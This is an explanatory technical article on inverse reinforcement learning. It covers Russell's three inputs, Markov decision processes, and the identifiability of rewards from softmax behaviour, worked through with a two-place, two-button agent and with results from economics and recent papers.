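# What data inverse reinforcement learning needs: behaviour, sensory inputs and a model of the environment

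## What does inverse reinforcement learning take in, and what does it return?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use the behaviour of an agent (a person, an animal or a program) to infer what it is trying to achieve. They start with the behaviour and look for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or act. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time.

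Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), and Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) reprints his wording. The observer, which can be a person or an algorithm, has measurements of the agent's behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances", measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, "including the agent's body". From these, the observer must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

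For a foraging bee, for example, the behaviour is where it flies, which flowers it visits and how long it stays, on calm and windy days and in rich and poor meadows. The sensory inputs are whatever reaches its eyes and antennae. They matter because a bee that passes a full flower may have no use for the nectar or may not have noticed the flower, and the flight path looks the same in both cases. The environment model covers where the flowers are, how fast they refill and what happens when the bee turns into the wind. It also includes the bee's body, because two bees with the same wants will fly differently if one has worn wings.

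*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) recounts that Russell posed the problem partly because the method could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. A modeller can list what matters to the bee (nectar, flight distance, time, the risk from wind and predators), but nobody knows in advance how the bee weighs these considerations. Russell had a standing interest in perception too, and in the abstract of a talk, *Uncertain Learning Agents*, he called partial observability perhaps the primary reason why intelligent agents need memory. His three inputs are roughly what a biologist would have to measure to study an animal, whereas an engineer who has built a robot already knows its sensors and joints.

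### States, actions and rewards

Most of the literature models the problem as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) defines this process with five parts: states, actions, a transition function, a discount factor and a reward function. A simple example, the two-place agent, can show what each part does. The agent is always in one of two places, A or B, and has two buttons. Button 1 keeps it where it is, and button 2 moves it to the other place.

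A **state**, s, is the agent's situation at one moment, here A or B. An **action**, a, is something the agent can do, here pressing button 1 or button 2. The **transition model**, P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, is the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The two buttons never fail, so every probability is 0 or 1. For example, P(A | A, 1) = 1 and P(B | A, 2) = 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The states, actions and transition model together make up the environment. The agent's body has no separate symbol, but the list of actions specifies what the body can do, and P specifies what happens as a result.

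A **policy**, π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The two-place agent presses button 1 with probability 0.8 at A and button 2 with probability 0.8 at B, so π(1 | A) = π(2 | B) = 0.8. It presses the other button with probability 0.2 in each place.

The **reward function**, r(s, a), gives a number for each state and action. For the two-place agent it consists of four numbers, and the observer knows none of them. The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step away it is. The two-place agent has γ = 0.5, so a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.5 one step later and 0.25 the step after that, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2.

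The **value function** is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given state onward. For an agent that follows policy π from state s, it is

Vπ(s) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Suppose, purely for practice, that every step at A pays 1 and every step at B pays 0. Wherever the two-place agent stands, its next state is A with probability 0.8. Write m for the average value of the next state, so that m = 0.8 Vπ(A) + 0.2 Vπ(B). Then Vπ(A) = 1 + 0.5m and Vπ(B) = 0.5m, which gives m = 1.6, Vπ(A) = 1.8 and Vπ(B) = 0.8.

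Could the agent do better? To answer that, one needs the value of a single action followed by the best possible behaviour:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

The second line is the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed this way of solving sequential choice problems. V without the subscript is the value under optimal behaviour. With the practice reward, the best plan is to always stay at A and to leave B immediately, which gives V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 1. The 80% habit therefore lowers the value by 0.2 in both places.

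That shortfall is a difficulty for the observer. A perfect optimiser takes the best action every time and mixes only between actions that are exactly equal in value, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, while the behaviour that people actually record is nearly always mixed. A common remedy is **softmax choice**, the assumption that an agent takes better actions more often without always taking the best:

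π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ), summed over all actions a′.

The number τ is the temperature. If two actions have values 3 and 2 and the temperature is 1, the agent picks the better one about 73% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure rises to 88%, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches certainty. An agent that chooses like this now will also choose like this later, so the Bellman equation changes along with the policy. The largest Q gives way to a smoothed maximum:

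V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ), summed over all actions a.

The two-place agent chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1. Softmax is an assumption about how the agent chooses, and it is not one of Russell's three inputs. For action values of 3 and 2, the log-sum-exp at this temperature is about 3.31, slightly above the better action's value.

### How three inputs became two

Russell's definition came without an algorithm. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng provided three in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They modelled the agent as acting in a Markov decision process, assumed that its behaviour was optimal, and characterised all the reward functions under which it would be. Their stated purposes still included "ascertaining the reward function being optimized by a natural system", along with teaching skills to machines, but the inputs were different from those in Russell's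 definition.

Sensory inputs were the first requirement to be dropped. In Ng and Russell's setting, a policy assigns an action to each state, which presupposes that the agent can tell which state it is in. Fischer describes this condition, full observability, as the case in which the sensor input suffices to identify the state. When it holds, a record of the states already includes everything relevant that the agent perceived, so researchers don't need to record its sensory inputs separately. The two-place agent meets this condition because it always perceives whether it is at A or at B, but a bee that cannot see into a flower does not.

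All three of Ng and Russell's algorithms still require a model of the environment, specifically a known transition model, as Adams and colleagues note. The first two also require the agent's complete policy. The third uses a finite set of trajectories instead of the policy, which Ng and Russell call the more realistic case. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), .... For the two-place agent, one might be (A, button 1), (A, button 1), (A, button 2), (B, button 2), (A, button 1). The observer could work out the policy from an endless supply of trajectories.

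Russell also wanted behaviour from a variety of circumstances, but this condition was dropped too, and its loss drew less attention. A policy in a single Markov decision process covers many states, but it describes behaviour under only one set of dynamics and one reward.

Later authors mostly kept the shorter list. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir defined the problem as learning the reward function from the dynamics of the system and the behaviour of an expert, as this literature usually calls the observed agent. Arora and Doshi likewise start from a set of trajectories and a decision process without its reward, but also assume that the observer has seen every trajectory perfectly. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), solutions generally take the environment as given, either explicitly as a transition function or implicitly as trajectories, from which an algorithm can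 learn how states follow one another.

Shortening the list of inputs made the problem solvable. This loses little for a robot arm in a laboratory, but more for the animals and people Russell had in mind, because whatever is no longer supplied as an input has to be assumed. *IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal for widening the method, points out that typical algorithms also assume a finite set of states, and that their designers often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or which actions were available. This is trivial when the only actions are pressing one of two buttons, but with a video of someone cooking dinner, somebody has to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and the inferred reward will depend on that decision.

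As for the output, it is always some description of a reward function, though the form varies. In a small environment it can be a plain table of numbers. Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state alone, which for the two-place agent would cut the unknowns from four to two. In a large environment the usual form is a weighted sum of features,

r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a),

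where each φ measures something the agent might care about and each w is a weight to infer. For the bee, φ₁ could be nectar and φ₂ flight distance. Pieter Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), with driving as an example of a task whose competing aims are hard to balance by hand. Ramachandran and Amir return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, which suits a problem where many rewards, including zero everywhere, can make the same behaviour optimal.

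The numerical distance between the inferred and the true reward is a poor guide to success, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Arora and Doshi recommend computing the best policy for the inferred reward, then comparing its value under the true reward with that of the agent's own policy. They call the difference the inverse learning error. Calculating it requires the true reward, so only researchers who set the reward themselves to test a method can use it.

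### Older versions of the question

Control engineers had studied a similar problem long before. They usually choose a cost to minimise, where reinforcement learning has a reward to maximise, and derive a controller from it. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question: for which cost, if any, is a given controller optimal? Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) credit him with posing this problem of inverse optimal control and solving it for systems with a one-dimensional input. They credit Stephen Boyd and colleagues with characterising the general case with linear dynamics and quadratic costs in 1994. Kalman's controller is a policy and his equations of motion are a transition model, so his problem already included two of Russell's inputs, behaviour and a model of the environment, but not sensory inputs.

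The engineers, however, cared more about stability than optimality, according to Adams and colleagues. They relied on a control-Lyapunov function (roughly, a mathematical guarantee that a controller can bring the system to rest), whereas inverse reinforcement learning relies on demonstrations. In 2012 Aghasadeghi and colleagues applied the control-theoretic methods to observed trajectories, and Adams and colleagues consider the two fields essentially interchangeable from then on. Arora and Doshi instead use "inverse optimal control" to mean learning the mapping from states to actions, which most other authors would call imitation.

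In 1987 the economist John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's statistical model of one-off choices to sequences of choices, and met the difficulty raised by the 80% habit above. An optimal policy picks one action per state, yet different people in what looks like the same state do different things. Rust supposed that the observer sees only part of the state, an approach that Rawat and Rust set out in detail. Each action carries an extra reward, ε(a), which varies from occasion to occasion and is known to the agent but not to the observer. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), which is optimal but looks random to the observer. If the extra rewards are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow exactly the softmax formula, with the spread of the extra rewards as the temperature.

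Machine learning researchers derived the same formula by adding to the reward a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. Rawat and Rust doubt that such a bonus explains how people behave, since it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own policy is. Something like Russell's second input returns in Rust's version, though, because the explanation depends entirely on the agent perceiving what the observer cannot.

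### Inferring a reward and copying a policy

If the aim is only to reproduce what the agent does, none of this may be necessary. Behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to the record by learning to predict the action from the state. Rawat and Rust stress that it works without assuming that the actions were optimal in any sense. It also needs no transition model. For the two-place agent, the fitted policy is just the two frequencies, 80% at A and 80% at B.

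The two approaches give different results when the environment changes. Suppose somebody rewires the buttons so that button 1 moves the agent and button 2 keeps it in place. The copy still presses button 1 at A, which now takes it away from A, and button 2 at B, which now keeps it at B. It ends up spending 80% of its time at B. An observer who had concluded that the agent is rewarded for being at A could combine that reward with the new transition model and compute a policy that reaches A and stays there. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued early on that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, because even slight changes in the dynamics can make a policy useless.

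The argument holds for the agent's actual reward. Adams and colleagues also call the reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning independent of the environment's dynamics, which is too strong. An agent that merely enjoyed pressing button 1 at A and button 2 at B could show the same 80% frequencies. After the rewiring, the plain copy would predict that agent's behaviour correctly, and the reward for being at A would not. The observer can therefore trust the learned reward to transfer only as far as they have grounds for choosing between the two explanations.

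Experiments have shown both the advantage and the drawback of estimating the reward first. Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared the approaches in 2013, and Adams and colleagues summarise the results. When the rewards were complicated and the dynamics unchanged, inverse reinforcement learning produced a worse policy because estimating the reward added error. It did clearly better when the rewards were simple or the experimenters had perturbed the dynamics. In 2017, Piot's group found that it could also do better with complicated rewards, provided that it had a good representation of the reward and of the transition function.

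Economists have an even stronger reason to want the reward, since they often ask about conditions that nobody has lived under. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that economists can learn almost nothing from past data about the effects of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under others. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied past behaviour could not have predicted these effects. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters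 from 110 million Google Maps trips. The routes computed from it improved on the earlier recommendations by 16–24% in a global measure of route quality.

The observer needs an environment model to infer the reward, and needs one again, possibly a different one, to use that reward. The table matches each of Russell's inputs to its formal counterpart and to its value for the two-place agent. Russell did not list the discount factor of 0.5 or the softmax rule with temperature 1, so they have no row, and the observer has to assume them.

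| Russell's input | Formal counterpart | For the two-place agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour over time, in a variety of circumstances | The policy π, or trajectories of states and actions | Button 1 on 80% of occasions at A, button 2 on 80% at B |
| Sensory inputs | Observations, identical to the states under full observability | The agent always perceives whether it is at A or at B |
| Model of the environment, including the body | The transition model P, with its states and actions | Button 1 stays, button 2 moves, and neither ever fails |

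## With perfect data from one environment, how much of the reward can be recovered?

Suppose the observer knows the transition model and the probability of every action in every state. If the agent chooses by softmax, one infinitely long record of its behaviour can supply both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that such an agent keeps trying every action, so the observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities, provided that it can get from any state to any other. The reward function is then the only unknown, but the observer still cannot determine it completely. How much remains unknown depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

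### A perfectly optimal agent

For an agent that always takes a best action, Ng and Russell derived an exact condition in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward that depends on the state alone makes the policy π optimal if and only if

(Pπ − Pₐ)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every action a.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. For each state, the table Pπ has a row giving the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows its policy. Pₐ is the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. The policy's value function, Vπ, must satisfy Vπ = R + γPπVπ, and Rawat and Rust give (I − γPπ)⁻¹R as the unique solution. The inequality therefore means that Vπ must be at least as large on average over the states the agent's own action leads to as over the states action a leads to. The reward for the present state drops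 out because the agent collects it whichever action it takes.

A flawless version of the two-place agent always presses button 1 at A and button 2 at B. Once it is at A it stays there, so V(A) = 2R(A). From B it collects R(B) once and then moves to A, so V(B) = R(B) + R(A). The inequality requires V(A) ≥ V(B), which simplifies to R(A) ≥ R(B). The observer therefore learns only that the reward at A is at least as large as the reward at B, not how big the difference is.

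The inequality also holds when its two sides are equal. If R is zero everywhere, all values are zero, and every line becomes 0 ≥ 0. The agent gets nothing whatever it does, so any behaviour is optimal, and the all-zero reward satisfies the inequality for every policy in every environment. So does any other constant reward.

Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives, which a linear program can find efficiently. In the two-place case, the program maximizes R(A) − R(B). Doubling the rewards doubles this gap, so someone must limit their size, and that limit alone determines the size of the answer. With a limit of 1, the program returns 1 for A and −1 for B, and with a limit of 10, it returns 10 and −10.

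Even more reward functions fit the same behaviour if the reward can depend on the action. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else always makes its policy optimal. The positive number can't differ freely from state to state, although Cao and colleagues write as if it could. If pressing button 1 at A earned a reward of 0.01 and pressing button 2 at B earned 1,000, an agent at A would do better to go to B.

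### A softmax agent

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its reward. The actual two-place agent presses the wrong button 20% of the time, and under softmax choice this frequency shows how much worse the wrong button is. With a temperature of 1, odds of 80 to 20 correspond to a difference in Q of log 4, or about 1.39. With a temperature of 2, the difference would be twice as large, so the scale depends on the temperature the observer assumes.

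But Q combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later, and behaviour reveals only the combination. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes exactly what this leaves open. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all next states s′.

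Part of this follows from rearranging the softmax formula, which implies that τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we replace Q(s, a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, then solve for the reward, we get the reward formula with the agent's true value function as v.

The surprising part is that any other v works equally well. To prove it, Cao and colleagues take the reward that the formula gives for an arbitrary v, compute the true value function V of an agent with that reward, and look at the difference g = (V − v)/τ. The smoothed Bellman equation turns into

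exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) exp(γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)), with the outer sum over all actions a.

Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It implies that, at the state where g is smallest, g is at least γ times an average of g over next states. This average is at least the smallest g, so the smallest g is at least γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, the smallest g cannot be negative. A similar argument shows that the largest g cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere and V equals v.

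Counting the unknowns gives the same result more quickly. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy provides k − 1 independent constraints for each state, because the probabilities in a state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In a grid of 100 squares with five actions, the observer has 500 unknowns and 400 constraints, and watching for longer adds no new constraints. The two-place agent has four unknowns and two constraints, which leaves v(A) and v(B) free.

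One of the free numbers is harmless, because if v is the same everywhere, the formula adds the same amount to every reward and the agent would behave identically in this or any other environment. Only differences between the values of v can change how the agent would behave in another environment.

### Potential shaping

The v-terms in Theorem 1 are an example of potential shaping, which was already known from work on training agents. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked which extra rewards a designer could add to speed up learning without changing what the agent eventually learns to do. They found that the designer can choose any function of the state, then add its discounted value at the next state to the reward and subtract its value at the current state. In Theorem 1, this function is −v.

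Adding v(s) − γv(s′) to the reward for each step from s to s′ doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, because the added terms cancel. Each step subtracts γv(s′), but the next step adds v(s′), which is worth γv(s′) when discounted back one step. Over an endless trajectory, only v of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't affect it.

Two rewards give a softmax agent the same policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic choice models in 2002. Cao and colleagues stated it for inverse reinforcement learning nearly two decades later. The feasible reward set, which contains every reward compatible with the data and the assumptions, is larger for a perfect optimiser, because the optimality inequality also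 leaves open how strongly the agent prefers one action to another.

### Two rewards for the two-place agent

The simplest choice is v = 0 in both places, which makes the reward the logarithm of the policy. Button 1 then gives a reward of −0.22 at A and −1.61 at B, and button 2 gives −1.61 at A and −0.22 at B. This reward depends on which button the agent presses in which place, but being at A is worth as much to the agent as being at B.

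Now suppose instead that the reward depends on the place only. Both buttons must then pay the same at A, and the formula gives

−0.22 + 0.5v(A) = −1.61 + v(A) − 0.5v(B),

so v(A) − v(B) = 2.77. The condition at B gives the same difference. Setting v(B) to 0 makes A worth 1.16 per step and B worth −1.61, a gap of 2.77. This agent has no interest in the buttons themselves and presses them only to get to A or to stay there.

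Both rewards produce the 80% frequencies exactly. Further observation in this environment cannot favour one over the other, because each possible record has the same probability under both.

The two rewards lead to different behaviour when the buttons are swapped, as in the earlier rewiring. With the first reward, all values are still zero after the swap, because the exponentials of the rewards in each place are the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1. The agent remains indifferent to where it ends up and presses button 1 at A 80% of the time. With the second reward, the agent still prefers to be at A, and button 2 now keeps it there, so it presses button 1 only 20% of the time.

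This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result, which holds in every environment. Their extra reward depends on the state the agent actually enters, whereas r(s, a) is a fixed table whose entries were calculated using the expected next state in the original environment. The second reward exceeds the first by 1.39 for button 1 at A and by 2.77 for button 2 at A. After the swap, the difference would remain pure shaping only if these two amounts were swapped too. The table doesn't change, so the difference now affects what the agent does.

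### Restrictions that pick out one reward

An observer who needs a single answer has to add an assumption. The most intuitive is probably that the reward depends only on states, since people often want things to be a certain way and don't care which muscles they use to get there. For the two-place agent, this assumption determines the reward except for the harmless constant. In general, whether it does so depends on the transition model. Kang states that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when only constant shaping functions produce a term that is the same for all actions. If neither button affected where the two-place agent went next, for example, its choices would carry no information about the places.

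The data can sometimes refute this assumption. The preference for heading to A must come from the same difference in value at both places, so the odds must match. If the agent pressed button 2 at B only 60% of the time while still pressing button 1 at A 80% of the time, no state-only reward would fit. More states and actions allow many more such checks. The two-place agent passes this check, but so would an agent that simply likes pressing those buttons. For that agent, a state-only reward gives the wrong prediction after the swap.

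Some algorithms rely on this assumption less visibly. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from an imitator's, while the imitator is trained to make its steps harder to distinguish. The classifier's score for a step has a reward part, g(s), and a shaping part, γh(s′) − h(s), which training is meant to separate correctly. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely, the total score equals log π(a | s), which the observer could have read directly from the policy. Recovering the reward from this score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, enough connections between the states and exact convergence. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is still ambiguous.

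Economists usually take another route and fix the reward of one action in every state. In Rust's 1987 model of when to replace a bus engine, this anchor action was replacement. Kang sets out how the rest follows, using an inversion that Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller published in 1993 and the identification theorem of Magnac and Thesmar. Suppose that button 1, which leaves the two-place agent where it is, pays 0 in both places. Differences in log probability give the differences in Q between the buttons. For the anchor action a₀, whose reward is known to be zero, the softmax formula and the Bellman equation combine into an equation with only the value function unknown:

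V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − τ log π(a₀ | s).

At A this becomes V(A) = 0.5V(A) + 0.22, so V(A) = 0.45. At B it becomes V(B) = 0.5V(B) + 1.61, so V(B) = 3.22. Given these values, Theorem 1 gives the remaining rewards, which are −2.77 for pressing button 2 at A and 2.77 for pressing it at B.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the environment stays the same, since every policy a softmax agent could show fits some reward with the anchor at zero. But it is misleading for anyone who wants to use the reward in a different environment. If the anchor's true reward were 5 in every state, setting it to zero would do no harm, because the error would be constant. But if the two-place agent cares only about place, the reward for staying at A is 2.77 higher than for staying at B,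 and an observer who sets both to zero gets the wrong reward and a badly wrong forecast. The table shows four rewards that fit the agent's behaviour exactly, with the prediction each gives after the swap.

| Assumption | Button 1 at A | Button 2 at A | Button 1 at B | Button 2 at B | Use of button 1 at A after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 in both places | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 | 80% |
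| Reward depends on place only | 1.16 | 1.16 | −1.61 | −1.61 | 20% |
| Button 1 pays 0 | 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 | 98% |
| Button 2 pays 0 | 0.92 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 61% |

If the place-only reward is the true one, the observer who anchored button 1 at zero expects 98% and sees 20%.

A natural anchor may not exist, or the agent may almost never choose it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore lets the observer fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of a single reward. The observer can use equal weights and assume that the rewards in each state sum to zero, which for the two-place agent gives the first row of the table plus a constant. A more useful option is to measure the average. If a hospital has separate records of patients' outcomes under the same treatment policy, and the outcome is what the doctors are trying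 to improve, the observer can measure the average reward in each state directly from these records. However, measurements of outcomes are not among Russell's three inputs.

### Deadlines and changing rewards

Everything so far concerns an agent that goes on forever. A deadline can help a great deal in recovering the reward, if the agent knows about it and its reward stays the same over time. Suppose the two-place agent has two presses left and nothing after them matters. Its choice on the last press then depends only on the immediate rewards. An agent that likes pressing particular buttons still presses button 1 at A 80% of the time. An agent that cares only about place has already received the reward for being at A, so the buttons are equally good and it presses each half the time. On the press before that, both agents choose button 1 at A 80% of the time, so an observer who missed the last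 press would see no difference between them.

Cao and colleagues prove that this works generally when the actions lead to sufficiently varied trajectories and the observer knows what the final state is worth. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, d + 1 steps are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The approach fails if the agent has to cycle through groups of states in a fixed order, because raising the rewards of one group and lowering those of the next by a suitable amount doesn't affect its choices.

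The argument from the deadline assumes a constant reward. If the reward can change from step to step, the observer can choose a new v at every step, and the deadline no longer helps. To limit this freedom, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for either the reward that changes the fewest times or one built from the fewest features. For the first, they work backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as a single reward fits the behaviour throughout, then starting a new one. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The second requires minimising the rank of a matrix, for which they use convex approximations.

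Both are versions of Occam's razor, so they can select a simple explanation that is wrong. If an agent gets a little more tired at every step, but a reward with one sudden change also fits its behaviour, the first method will return the reward with the sudden change. Several constant rewards may also fit the interval between two changes, in which case the algorithm returns one of them.

### Averaging over the feasible set

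An observer who assumes nothing about the form of the reward must still decide what to do in a new environment. One option is to pick any reward from the feasible set and hope it works there. Another is to choose the policy whose greatest possible loss is smallest, but this tends to be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare these approaches and favour averaging over the feasible rewards instead.

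The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average unless limits are imposed. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, as Ramachandran and Amir did, makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the agent. They instead limit the agent's values and the advantages of its actions (how far each action's value falls below the value of the state), which gives all the relevant policies equal weight. In every state that a perfect optimiser visits, the average reward, or centroid, is then 1 for the actions it takes and 0 for the others. For a softmax agent that visits every state, the centroid is log π(a | s), up to a change of scale.

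The average is again the v = 0 reward. By Theorem 1, the reward depends linearly on v, and each v(s) can take any value in a range symmetric about zero, so the positive and negative values cancel. Averaging selects the one kind of explanation in which the agent cares about its own actions and not about where they take it, so it isn't a neutral choice.

Lazzati and Metelli demonstrated the consequence in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, with one action for each of four directions and one for staying put. They then reversed the directions, so that the "left" action moved the agent to the right. Policies computed from the centroid tended to repeat the expert's original actions in the squares it had visited. This is sensible if the expert was demonstrating a sequence of actions, but if it was walking to the door, the same actions in the reversed grid will take the agent away from it.

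The v = 0 reward also shows that a good fit proves little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that copying the policy and using its logarithm as the reward already gives the best possible fit to the data. A softmax agent with this reward reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability, even if the real agent doesn't choose by softmax. A record from one endless environment therefore cannot test the softmax assumption unless the observer also restricts the reward.

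### Predictions that hold for every feasible reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that the difference in value between any two policies in the original environment is the same under every feasible reward, so the policies can be compared without knowing which reward is the true one. This follows from the cancellation described above, because shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, v of the starting state.

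For example, the observer can calculate how much the two-place agent loses through its occasional wrong presses. If the agent starts at A, a policy that always presses button 1 at A is worth −0.45 with the v = 0 reward, and the 80% habit is worth −1.00. With the place-only reward, the figures are 2.33 and 1.77. The loss is 0.55 in both cases. An observer who only wants to improve on the agent's performance in the environment where it already works therefore doesn't need to choose among the rewards.

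Behaviour reveals less about how states compare. Under the v = 0 reward, starting at A is worth the same to the agent as starting at B, while under the place-only reward, starting at A is worth 2.77 more. The agent's behaviour can't show which is true. Shehab and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone who moves from one location to another may like the second or dislike the first.

The observer can also predict the effect of adding a known amount to the reward for an action. Suppose each press of button 2 at A earns an extra 1, in the units of the agent's own reward. Any two feasible rewards differ by shaping, and they still differ by the same shaping after the addition, so they imply the same new behaviour. The agent will press button 2 at A 37% of the time instead of 20%. A tax on car purchases is close to this case, provided the observer already knows how much a given sum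 matters to the buyer and the tax changes nothing else about the buyer's circumstances.

However, the change has to be a known amount. Multiplying button 2's reward at A by 0.9 would raise it from −1.61 to −1.45 under the v = 0 reward, so the agent would press the button more often. Under the place-only reward, the same change would lower it from 1.16 to 1.05, and the agent would press the button less often.

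Once the transition model or the discount factor changes, the predicted behaviour depends on which reward the observer picked. The swapped buttons showed this for the transition model. The same happens with the discount factor if the two-place agent becomes more patient, with γ rising from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that likes pressing particular buttons still presses button 1 at A 80% of the time, since neither place offers a better future, while one that cares about place now presses it 92% of the time. A record of the agent's behaviour at the higher γ, or in an environment with different transitions, would distinguish the two rewards.

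## What does watching the same agent in several environments add?

Russell's definition asked for behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", and this phrase does formal work. A record from one environment leaves one free number for each state, because any value function fits the behaviour. If the observer also sees the agent under different dynamics, a second unknown value function appears, so at first there are more unknowns. But the reward has to be the same in both environments. Write v₁, π₁ and P₁ for the first environment and v₂, π₂ and P₂ for the second. The reward formula from Cao and colleagues then applies twice, and the two results must agree for every state and action:

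τ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = τ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

The observer knows everything here except v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations for 2n unknown values.

### The two-place agent with its buttons swapped

Suppose the observer watches the two-place agent both before and after somebody swaps its buttons. The agent presses button 1 at A and button 2 at B 80% of the time before the swap and 20% of the time after it. With the logarithms on the right, the four equations are:

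Button 1 at A: 0.5v₁(A) − v₂(A) + 0.5v₂(B) = −1.39

Button 2 at A: v₁(A) − 0.5v₁(B) − 0.5v₂(A) = 1.39

Button 1 at B: 0.5v₁(B) − v₂(B) + 0.5v₂(A) = 1.39

Button 2 at B: v₁(B) − 0.5v₁(A) − 0.5v₂(B) = −1.39

Only three of the four equations are independent, because the first and third add up to the same thing as the second and fourth. The system therefore has rank 3. Adding the same amount to all four values changes none of the left-hand sides, so we can choose one value freely. If we set v₁(B) to 0, the solution is v₁(A) = v₂(A) = 2.77 and v₂(B) = 0, and the reward formula gives 1.16 for either button at A and −1.61 for either button at B.

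This is the place-only reward. Previously the observer could reach it only by assuming that buttons don't matter, but now the observer can infer it from the behaviour. If the agent had kept to its 80% habit after the swap, the right-hand sides would all have been zero, all four values would have been equal, and the reward would have been the logarithm of the policy plus a constant, which is the reward of the agent that likes pressing particular buttons.

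### When are two environments enough?

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are different enough in a particular sense, but the condition was awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, take the transition table Pₐ from each environment and write the two blocks

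[ I − γ₁Pₐ¹   I − γ₂Pₐ² ]

side by side, where the raised numbers label the environments. Then stack these rows for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the two-place agent, that is the 3 found above. The calculation needs only the dynamics and the discount factors, so an experimenter can do it before observing anyone. For three environments, the required rank of the corresponding matrix is 3n − 1.

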